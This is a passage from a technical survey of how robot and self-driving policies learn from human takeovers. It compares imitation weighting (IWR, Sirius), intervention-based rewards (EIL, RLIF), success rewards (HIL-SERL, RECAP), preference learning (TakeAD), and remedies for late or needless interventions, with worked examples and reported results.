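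Collecting takeovers over repeated rounds mattered less than the theory might suggest. When one operator collected them all in a single large round, success was about the same on the threading task and about 7 points lower on the coffee task.

### Sirius and its four kinds of data

IWR still gives a robot's smooth movement the same weight as its last second before a collision. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, which sorts frames into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and pre-intervention segments. Corrections get half the total weight, pre-intervention frames get none, demonstrations keep their actual share of the data, and ordinary robot actions get the rest.

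Suppose the 500 corrections above came from 20 takeovers, and the other 9,500 frames include 2,000 from demonstrations. Sirius counts the 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds, as the pre-intervention segment:

| Class | Frames | Actual share | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 500 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Pre-intervention | 300 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
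| Robot actions | 7,200 | 72% | 30% | 0.42 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook) and two real ones (placing gears on shafts and packing coffee pods into a drawer). The policies used camera images and started from 30 to 80 demonstrations. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks, beating the best competing methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the real robot. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials, so a single trial changes the success rate by about 3 percentage points. In simulation, treating any of the three special classes as ordinary robot data made the policy worse.

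The Sirius paper measured human workload as the share of recorded frames in which the person had control. This share fell over the rounds on all four tasks, and by more than with IWR. On the nut task, takeovers became both rarer and shorter. The measure leaves out time spent watching, though, and a single operator had to watch the robot constantly. *ARMADA* (2025), which presents a rival system, found a more modest effect when it tested Sirius. Over three rounds, the intervention rate fell by 8.8 percentage points with Sirius and 23.3 with ARMADA. Part of that gap may exist because ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, so its rate had further to fall.

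Sirius also tested keeping only some of the data. On the nut task, the system stored just 500 of more than 3,000 recorded attempts, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The policy performed as well as or better than one trained on every attempt, and it trained twice as fast. Although DAgger's rule of keeping everything is the one with a theoretical proof, it is therefore not always the best rule in practice.

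### The same idea in larger models

Recent work applies corrections to VLAs, often with large gains. In *Recova* (2026), DAgger raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent. When the robot practised drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. *EgoSteer* (2026) reports that success rose from 22.5 to 62.5 per cent after 8.3 hours of DAgger. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), three rounds raised a clothes-folding robot's success rate from 58 to 93 per cent.

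A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the same effort spent on demonstrations would have achieved less. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compared the two directly on seven tasks and found that short corrections improved policies more than extra full demonstrations did. Its robot-gated version did so with about 74 per cent less added recording time. Together with the IWR results, this is fairly good evidence that a minute of correction improves a policy more than a minute of demonstration once the policy can already do part of the task.

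Researchers still disagree about which frames should be given weight. *DexHiL* (2026), which applies class weights to a VLA controlling a robot hand, keeps only the stretch from the last takeover to the end of the task. This removes failed attempts, but also any good movements before them. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that corrections also contain detours and clumsy recoveries. It weights each short series of human or robot actions by whether the series brings the task closer to completion, and reports 91 per cent success over four tasks.

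### Can the policy become better than the person?

A common objection to imitation is that a policy cannot outperform the expert it copies, and Prakash and colleagues accept this limit for their own system. They report that their best policy reaches about 87 per cent of the expert's success rate, although the averages in their results give about 85 per cent. The expert completed only 71 per cent of runs in familiar conditions and just over 40 per cent in a new town, partly because other vehicles blocked the road.

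A policy can be steadier than the driver it imitates. Suppose a driver means to steer 0.10, but their hand wavers between 0.08 and 0.12. Training with squared error pulls the network towards the average, which removes random errors like these but not consistent ones. If the driver always brakes late, the policy will learn to brake late. Averaging can also do harm. If people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average path runs into it.

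Many robots still fall some way short of the limit set by human performance. With a person helping, the Sirius robot completed every task, while the policy alone still failed at times. The limit matters more where people are slow or imprecise, since more corrections of the same quality won't make the policy faster or more exact. Reinforcement learning offers a way to exceed it. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections to restrict how far such learning may depart from the person's actions, allowing less departure where people correct consistently and more where their corrections vary.

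### When corrections crowd out ordinary behaviour

Raising the weight of corrections can make the policy better at recovering from trouble but worse at the ordinary driving it does 95 per cent of the time. When corrections and ordinary frames have equal shares, training would make an adjustment that lowers the error on corrections by 0.01 and raises it on ordinary frames by 0.009. That adjustment raises the average error over the original 10,000 frames by about 0.008.

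Liu and colleagues tested for this effect by varying the share of corrections in their two simulated tasks. Performance peaked at 50 per cent and fell on either side. They attribute the fall at higher shares to less variety in the training data. The best share probably depends on the task and on how many different corrections there are. With 500 corrections at a weight of 10, training relies heavily on a few takeovers, and the network may memorise them. The driving results in CARLA are consistent with this. Adding critical states without a replay buffer helped in familiar weather, but in new weather success dropped from 47 to 27 per cent between the second and third rounds.

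*EgoSteer* found that recovery movements learned through DAgger also helped on new tasks. But *OopsieRecover* (2026) argues that imitation generalises only with enough corrections in similar situations, and it does not retrain the policy on them. Instead, a model that handles both images and language proposes reasons for each correction, such as keeping a cup upright, and the system keeps those that fit the recorded interventions. When one of these reasons applies later, the policy generates several possible movements and the system picks the one that best respects it. This leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, but it works only if at least one of the candidate movements is good.

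## How can the decision to intervene serve as a reward or a preference?

When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a policy that copies the correction learns to brake hard at the last moment, although slowing down earlier would be better. The timing of the intervention is more useful evidence than the braking itself, because it shows that something went wrong in the preceding seconds. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) uses a similar example to argue that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well.

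Imitation depends on how well the person corrects. Other training methods also use the person's decision to step in or not, turning it into a reward (a number the system is trained to maximise) or a preference (a judgement that one action is better than another).

### What a person approves by not intervening

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the supervisor considers some actions in some situations good enough, leaves the machine alone while it keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it does not. Not intervening then counts as approval, even if the supervisor would have acted differently.

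Their method, EIL, learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. A high score is bad, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest score. Unlike an ordinary value function, this Q does not predict how the rest of the run will go. It only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint, where B is a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for machine actions that the person let pass.
- Q(s, a) > B for the machine's last actions before a takeover.
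- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the person's action and a′ is any alternative.

Each broken constraint adds a penalty equal to the size of the violation. Spencer and colleagues set the threshold B to 0, so an approved action with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a bad action with a score of −0.2 adds 0.2. An approved action with a score of −0.4 or −4 adds nothing. The policy only has to learn to separate acceptable actions from bad ones, which takes less data than ranking every action.

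Suppose a run lasts 70 steps and the person takes over at step 51. The first 35 steps count as approved, the next 15 as bad, and the last 20 as examples to imitate. The bad stretch is 15 steps long because the test car's controller plans 15 steps (about three metres) ahead. Engineers can also mark the start of the takeover as bad because the car is still somewhere it should not be, even though the person's action may be right.

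HG-DAgger uses only the third constraint. Spencer and colleagues show that a policy trained this way can imitate recoveries perfectly and still be very bad at avoiding the situations that require them, because nothing in its training encourages it to avoid them. The first two constraints are enough by themselves for a guarantee similar to DAgger's, so in principle a person could train a policy using only an emergency stop button.

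Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 fixed manoeuvres by scoring hand-built features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so its controller was not end-to-end. The car learned to turn right without collisions after 311 steps of human control with EIL and 223 with HG-DAgger, while behaviour cloning had not learned the turn after 1,680. However, HG-DAgger's final policy weaved. Its steering jerkiness, a measure of how fast the steering angle changes, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. They attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which was mostly jerky recoveries and left out the smooth driving that the person had approved.

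EIL's results also depend on the supervisor. In simulation, a program that intervened at the slightest fault had to supply more corrections, because it kept the car out of the varied situations it would have learned most from. The car also learned little from a program that rarely intervened. In a racing game, the supervising program often gave very different scores to similar situations, and both EIL and HG-DAgger soon stopped improving.

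### A penalty for each intervention

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, had already used interventions to train a real car by reinforcement learning. The car earned more reward the further it drove before the safety driver took over. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) does without the distance and penalises only the intervention:

1. Run the policy while a person watches.
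2. When the person intervenes, give a reward of −1 to the transition just before it. A transition consists of a situation, the action taken and the situation that followed.
3. Give every other transition a reward of 0.
4. Let the person drive for a few steps if they wish, then return control to the policy.
5. Add all the transitions to the dataset, retrain the policy to collect as much reward as possible, and repeat.

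Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions through the rule

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Here Q is an ordinary value estimate, so higher is better. With γ = 0.99, the action that led directly to the takeover has a value of −1. An action ten steps earlier has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, and one a hundred steps earlier about −0.37. Over many runs, actions that usually end in a takeover get lower values than actions that seldom do. Nobody has to decide in advance how many steps to blame, as the designers of EIL did.

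The reward has an obvious loophole. A robot that stands still earns 0, the best possible total, unless the person treats standing still as a mistake. Distance driven does not have this problem. RLIF therefore needs people to intervene mainly when the policy behaves badly, and Luo and colleagues express this as a formula. The person intervenes with probability 0.95 if

Q_ref(s, person's action) > Q_ref(s, policy's action) + δ,

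and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Q_ref stands for the person's judgement of how good an action is, and δ for how much worse the policy's action has to be before they react. The person's judgement can be much better than their own control of the robot.

This separation also explains why RLIF might outperform imitation. Suppose the best possible policy scores 100, and a person scores 60 but judges actions as well as a policy that scores 95. In theory, DAgger would then fall short of the best policy by at most 40 points plus a term for learning errors, and RLIF by at most 5 plus a similar term. These limits hold only if people intervene as the formula describes.

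Luo and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, using programs of varying skill as the experts. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert:

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
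| | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | about 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With poor experts, RLIF did far better than HG-DAgger, as the argument predicts. Random interventions are a useful control because their timing contains no information about mistakes. They cut RLIF's score from 103 to 19 on the walker with the weakest expert, but only from 108 to 104 on the hopper with the middling expert, so most of RLIF's success in that case must come from something other than the timing of interventions. Copying the expert also remains competitive when the expert is excellent. With the best walker expert, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

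The informed interventions came from a trained value function, which may be more consistent than a person. Less accurate value functions led to worse policies, so Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm that received camera images. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success after seven rounds.

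### Rewarding success instead

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which rewards the robot for completing the task and does not penalize interventions. A person intervenes to show the robot ways to succeed that it would rarely find by trial and error.

The reward comes from a classifier, a network that decides from camera images whether the task is complete. An operator collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes, and the trained classifier's accuracy usually exceeds 95 per cent. The robot receives a positive reward for completing the task and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in some tasks. Future rewards are discounted, so faster successes are worth more. With γ = 0.99, a success 50 steps away is worth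 0.61 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.37, which gives the policy an incentive to work faster than the person did.

HIL-SERL stores its data in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the RL buffer collects data during training. Human corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the RL buffer. Each training step draws half its samples from each buffer.

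Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps of demonstrations and 2,000 of corrections, and the RL buffer holds the same corrections and 48,000 steps of the robot's own actions. If half the draws come from each buffer, the chance of drawing a given correction is 0.5/5,000 + 0.5/50,000 = 0.00011, and the chance of drawing a given robot action is 0.5/50,000 = 0.00001. Training therefore uses each correction 11 times as often as each robot action. This resembles the weighting in IWR, but here the policy does not have to copy the correction. It learns how valuable the correction was and may find a better action.

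The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. For most tasks, the researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, trained on the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers:

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation (%) | Time per attempt, imitation (s) | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL (s) |
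|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
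| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | n/a | n/a |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The Jenga and pan tasks are too fast for a person to correct. HIL-SERL learned them without takeovers, and its baseline on these tasks is plain behavior cloning of 50 and 200 demonstrations.

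Further tests separate the effect of corrections from that of reinforcement learning. They compare imitation with corrections, reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations but no corrections, and reinforcement learning with corrections. The success rates were 41, 0 and 100 per cent respectively on the dashboard task, and 29, 48 and 100 per cent on the memory-card task. Corrections therefore mattered most where the robot was unlikely to succeed by chance, and reinforcement learning turned a partial skill into a reliable one.

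Luo and colleagues warn operators against long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. If the operator regularly completes the task, the robot's earlier mistakes appear to lead to success, so their estimated value rises. The policy may then learn to rely on the operator to finish. Short corrections, after which the robot has to continue alone, reduce this problem.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint from Tsinghua University, tries to correct the values directly. After each intervention, training lowers the estimated values of up to ten preceding robot actions relative to a reference action, which a second model learns from successful human control. The method also encourages the policy to stay close to what people did, without penalising small departures. Across five tasks, it succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of attempts and first reached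 90 per cent after 18 to 63 minutes of training.

In the same tests, HIL-SERL reached only 0 to 17 per cent and did worse than HG-DAgger on every task. Its earlier results were perfect, but the new tests used a different robot, an adapted version of the software and, it appears, much shorter training, any of which could explain the gap. The tests do at least show that HIL-SERL's success does not transfer easily to a new set-up. It is unclear how much ReF-HIL gains from lowering the values after interventions, because Luo and colleagues did not test that step separately from the rest of its value training.

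On a cable-routing task, a policy that also had to imitate the reference action succeeded 45 per cent of the time after about 70 minutes, compared with 90 per cent for a policy without this requirement. This fits the idea that imitation can eventually hold a policy back, but the evidence is weak because each version was trained only once.

### Labelling actions by their advantage

HIL-SERL trains a separate small policy for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a method named RECAP to train π\*0.6, a VLA, to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the following loop:

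1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator may take over during some of them.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts to estimate how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty at the end.
3. Software uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of each action.
4. The VLA trains on all the data, with a label on each action that marks its advantage as positive or negative.

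The advantage is

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now),

where V is the value function's estimate, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Take a task that lasts at most 1,000 steps, and suppose V is −0.40, or about 400 steps from success. If V is −0.30 after 50 steps, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05, because the robot has done about 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If it drops the shirt and V falls to −0.42, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.42 + 0.40 = −0.07.

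An action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The VLA receives the label as a few words of text and learns to reproduce the action that goes with it. This is still supervised learning, but the labels let the policy learn from poor attempts without treating them as good ones. During deployment, the software always supplies the positive label, which steers the VLA towards the better actions.

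RECAP always labels corrections as positive, whatever the value function estimates. This assumes that operators always correct well, an assumption RLIF was designed to avoid. The robot's actions just before a takeover get no automatic penalty, because the value function determines their labels, as it does for the robot's other actions. RECAP therefore uses the operator's corrections and the attempt's outcome, but makes no direct use of the decision to intervene.

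Amin and colleagues compared throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, with that of the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. Throughput more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and the failure rate roughly halved. The robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which they tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

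Some of these gains needed no corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers, and throughput rose by 50 per cent. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one shirt with its collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

Each round of box assembly combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Neither that result nor the gains on espresso and varied laundry can show how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to help mainly with large mistakes and finding new solutions. They consider corrections a poor way to improve speed, because a takeover interrupts the task and operators cannot correct with consistent quality.

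The training method matters as well as the data. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used the same recordings to train a policy by weighted imitation, which gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage. The resulting policy succeeded fairly often but worked much more slowly than the one trained with RECAP.

### Preferring the correction to the machine's plan

If a log contains both the correction and the plan the machine would have followed, the two form a pair. The correction is the chosen option and the plan is the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method first used for language models, trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward. A simple version of the loss is

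loss = −log σ( β [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − m ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an option, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and m are constants.

With β and m both at 0.1, a policy that gives the correction a probability of 0.1 and its own mistaken plan 0.4 has a loss of 0.82. If both probabilities are 0.3, the loss is 0.74. Imitation only pushes up the probability of the correction. That probability might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 at the expense of other plans while the mistake stays at 0.4, and the car would still make the mistake. The preference loss also pushes down the probability of the mistake. PHIL, which shows operators a robot's planned path, trains on a similar comparison.

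*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies preference learning to an end-to-end driving policy that chooses among 4,096 paths and a small set of pedal and steering commands. The "expert" that takes over is a rule-based program in the CARLA simulator, not a person. It has access to the exact position and speed of every vehicle. It runs alongside the policy and takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.

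Each round of training has two stages. In the first, the policy imitates the program's actions, using the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far, as in DAgger. In the second, it trains on pairs from the latest takeovers. The rejected plan in each pair is the plan to which the policy currently assigns the highest probability, not the plan that triggered the takeover. Once the correction becomes the most likely plan, the pair has no further effect.

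The test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult simulated routes. After four rounds, the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 61.8 to 71.4. The share of routes completed on time without violations rose from 25 to 41 per cent. The reported improvement of 12.5 per cent over the previous best method matches the gain over DriveTransformer-Large, which scored 63.5. The gain over DriveAdapter, which scored 64.2 and also had more detailed navigation information, is about 11 per cent. The rule-based program scored 96.

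Liu and colleagues also compared the two stages:

| Further training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| Preference only | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, then preference | 65.9 | 34.9 |

Preference learning alone completed nearly as many routes successfully as both stages together, about four fewer out of 220. Combining the stages improved the driving score more clearly. After all four rounds, the policy drove better, but its average distance from the recorded paths in an open-loop test had grown slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so a developer who relied on recordings alone would have rejected the improved version.

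The program never gets distracted and always uses the same rules, so these results do not show how well preference learning works with human takeovers. Liu and colleagues write that academic researchers have hardly studied the question, because no takeover data from real cars is openly available.

### When to use which

Imitation is the natural starting point when the person has a skill that the machine lacks. It needs no further practice by the machine and may be enough for the task. On the cable-clip task, imitation with HG-DAgger reached a 95 per cent success rate, so reinforcement learning could improve little except speed.

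Reward is the better choice when people recognise trouble but control the machine clumsily, or when the machine should become faster than they are. However, the machine then has to practise by trying actions that may fail. A robot can drop a memory card many times, but a car in traffic cannot experiment so freely, and RLIF leaves the safety of such practice for future work. RECAP explores more cautiously. It collects attempts in batches and mostly follows the current policy, with corrections helping it to find alternatives.

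The choice of reward also affects what the person has to do. A penalty for interventions needs no definition of success, which helps with tasks like unfolding cloth, where a check for success is hard to program. But any mistake the person misses looks like good behaviour. A reward for success is less sensitive to the person's timing, as long as a person or classifier can reliably tell whether the task is complete.

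Preference learning suits cars better than trial and error because it can use existing logs and needs no score for the outcome. However, it needs the machine's plan from the same moment as the correction, and that plan must be worse than the correction. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left and the car had planned to pass it safely on the right, the pair teaches the car to avoid a good plan. On robots, pairs are also hard to obtain because an arm can rarely return to exactly the same situation and try the alternative. Action Preference Optimization, a 2025 method for VLAs, therefore labels individual actions as desirable or undesirable, without needing matched pairs.

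## What if people intervene too late, needlessly or badly?

Most of the training methods above treat takeovers as correct, so they work best when the person steps in promptly, for a good reason, and then acts well. Supervisors sometimes get the timing, the reason or the action wrong, and each kind of mistake affects the next policy differently.

### Three faults

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before the crash, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path. Recordings of last-second braking in traffic have the same drawback. Inattention can cause delay, but people who supervised simulated cars for Zhu and colleagues also sometimes saw the car going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. Delays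 may also grow as the policy improves, because people come to trust it.

A needless takeover penalises sound behaviour. Suppose a car starts to move into a long enough gap in the next lane, but the driver hasn't seen the gap and steers back. A policy that imitates the driver learns to stay in its lane when the gap is open. RLIF penalises whatever came just before an intervention, so it would lower the value of starting the lane change. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn that such takeovers can discourage appropriate manoeuvres, but they don't estimate how common the takeovers are. Sorting takeovers by cause could filter out some needless ones before training.

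The clearest example of clumsy takeovers is in *ROVE* (2026), where operators use a virtual-reality headset and motion capture to control a humanoid robot's whole body and both hands. They take over when the robot is close to failing, and even skilled operators often pull a hand back, hesitate or need time to get used to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this behavior. It often hesitated, and it did worse than a policy trained only on complete demonstrations, both at erasing a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster.

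Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay separately, using a simulated humanoid. A program took over once the policy's recent errors added up to a set limit, and a higher limit meant a longer delay. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Runs also ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

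Late interventions do even more harm to methods that treat the absence of an intervention as approval. On a simulated highway with human supervisors, every test run of a policy trained with EIL, one such method, ended early because the car hit something, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The policy covered about a quarter of the distance that HG-DAgger's did. Zhu and colleagues blame the assumption of approval, since bad driving also goes uncorrected until a slow supervisor intervenes.

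### Moving the correction back in time

One remedy is to relabel the actions recorded just before a takeover. Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, trained a small remote-controlled car to drive among pedestrians on a campus. The car kept a short record of its latest camera images and actions, and when a person intervened, the software changed the recorded actions to resemble the correction. In their tests, linear changes worked better than logarithmic or exponential ones.

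Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, call this backtracking. It assumes that the car was still acting correctly M steps before the takeover. With linear interpolation, the new label for the frame j steps before the takeover is

a(t − M) + (1 − j/M) × (a\*(t) − a(t − M)),

where a(t − M) is the car's action at that earlier moment and a\*(t) is the person's first correction. Suppose M is 4, the car was steering straight ahead (0) and the person steers −0.4. The three frames in between then get the labels −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so the policy learns to start turning earlier and more gently. Sirius, by comparison, gives the frames before a takeover no weight. This avoids copying the mistake but puts nothing in its place.

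Their other remedy is to have the policy predict a goal a short time ahead and then choose actions to reach it. Late and timely corrections look different at first, but both may have the car back in the middle of its lane a second later, so the delay affects the goal less than the steering. In the CARLA simulator, goals 1.25 seconds ahead worked better than nearer or more distant ones. With goals and backtracking combined, the car drove longer and farther between interventions than with either alone. The expert in these tests was a conventional controller combined with a person, so the results don't isolate the effect of human reaction time.

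Backtracking also relies on the person reacting within M steps. If a distracted driver reacts later than that, the interpolation starts from an action that was already wrong. If the takeover was needless, backtracking makes things worse by spreading the correction over earlier frames.

### Asking people how late they were

Zhu and colleagues drop the fixed delay and have supervisors rate each takeover on a four-point scale. A 1 means that the car had made a minor mistake, 2 that it would crash within ten steps, 3 that only immediate action could save it, and 4 that it had crashed or that the person could no longer prevent a crash.

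The software uses the ratings to decide which stretches of driving it can fairly compare. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover rated 3, and another passed without a takeover while the person was alert enough to react at level 2. The first stretch must be worse, because its errors exceeded the tolerance at level 3, while the second stretch stayed within the lower tolerance at level 2. If the person had been so inattentive in the second stretch that only a crash would have made them react, the software would not compare the two, because the lack of a takeover would not show how good the driving was. From many such pairs, a network learns to score how bad each action is, and the policy then learns to imitate the corrections while keeping this score low.

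On the simulated highway, 34 per cent of this policy's runs ended early, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Some of the gain came from extra recordings of the car driving, and sometimes crashing, without a supervisor, since 50 per cent of runs ended early when these were left out. At a junction where other cars often blocked the road, the policy completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger and crashed slightly less often.

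The method relies on people being able to judge afterwards how late they took over. When the software used the level of alertness people had been asked to adopt instead of their own ratings, 58 per cent of highway runs ended early. That is still better than HG-DAgger, but the ratings clearly matter a lot. Ordinary drivers are unlikely to rate every takeover, so a carmaker needs a method that works without ratings.

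### Rewriting the seconds before a takeover

Ren and colleagues used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. An end-to-end system drove the cars while drivers or safety testers supervised. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and after a takeover. Navigation accounted for 35.8 per cent of the problems, lane changes for 33.5 per cent and avoiding obstacles for 22.3 per cent.

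The policy receives data from seven cameras and from lidar, a laser range finder. It proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, picks one and repeats the process ten times a second. In ordinary imitation, the training target for each frame is the path the car took over the next six seconds. Just before a takeover, that path includes both the car's mistake and the driver's correction. Four seconds before the driver brakes, for instance, it contains four seconds of the mistake followed by two seconds of the correction, and imitation teaches the policy to reproduce all six.

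To get better targets, the software first makes five copies of the recorded path in which the correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier. For a shift of Δ seconds, the position s seconds from now becomes

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ),

where p is the recorded position relative to where the car is now. In other words, the software skips the first Δ seconds and slides the rest of the path back to the car's current position. If the driver started braking three seconds from now, the copy with a two-second shift starts braking after one second. The log continues well past the takeover, so real driving fills the end of the path. The software rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees.

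These shifts don't account for the shape of the road. When a sanitation worker stepped into a car's path, the shifted copies moved aside earlier, as the car should have. But on a sharply curved ramp, some copies turned too early and left the road. The software therefore adds the policy's own 32 paths and three random variations of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted copies, this gives 134 candidates for each frame.

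A separate network, the scorer, ranks the candidates. In one part of its training, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the path that the car actually took. Frames from the six seconds before a takeover count only a tenth as much as other frames here. In the other part, which uses only those pre-takeover frames, the scorer learns to rank the recorded path lower than the alternatives:

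loss = log(1 + exp(s(recorded) − s(alternatives))),

where s(recorded) is the score of the recorded path and s(alternatives) is a type of average over the other candidates. If the recorded path scores one point above this average, the loss is 1.31, and if it scores two points below, the loss is 0.13. Nobody tells the scorer which alternative is right. It has to infer this from ordinary driving and from what people did after taking over.

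The software then replaces a training target only if the frame falls within the six seconds before a takeover and the best candidate scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced about 34 per cent of the targets in that window. In the last step, distillation, the policy learns to produce the revised paths itself. This step changes only the parts of the network that propose and choose paths. The car doesn't need the scorer, so its computer does no extra work.

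This procedure partly protects against needless takeovers. If a driver cancelled a sound lane change, the car's original plan is among the candidates and may score highest in the frames before the takeover. From the takeover onward, however, the policy is trained to copy the driver, so it still learns the needless correction. The scorer is also trained on the assumption that the recorded path before a takeover is usually worse than the alternatives. That assumption would often be wrong if many takeovers were needless and did no harm.

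### Did the new targets help?

Ren and colleagues built a closed-loop test from takeovers that they had kept out of training. They reconstructed the scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that can move over time. Software can then render what the car's sensors would have picked up from a new position. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, such as not hitting vehicles, obstacles or kerbs. The results for 587 scenes were:

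| Situation | Deployed policy (%) | Direct imitation (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junction | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| **All scenes** | **70.87** | **75.30** | **81.60** |

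Direct imitation had five fewer successes than the deployed policy in the 245 scenes where another vehicle cut in, and one fewer in the 49 where the car had to pass an obstacle. These differences are weak evidence that imitation did harm. The overall gain is more convincing, as the full method succeeded in 479 scenes, compared with 442 for direct imitation and 416 for the deployed policy. In one scene, the deployed policy braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian. The new policy braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time.

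Training the policy directly to raise the scorer's ratings gave 77.34 per cent, and choosing new targets by fixed rules gave 75.13, about the same as direct imitation. Ren and colleagues also changed parts of their own method:

| Version | Success (%) |
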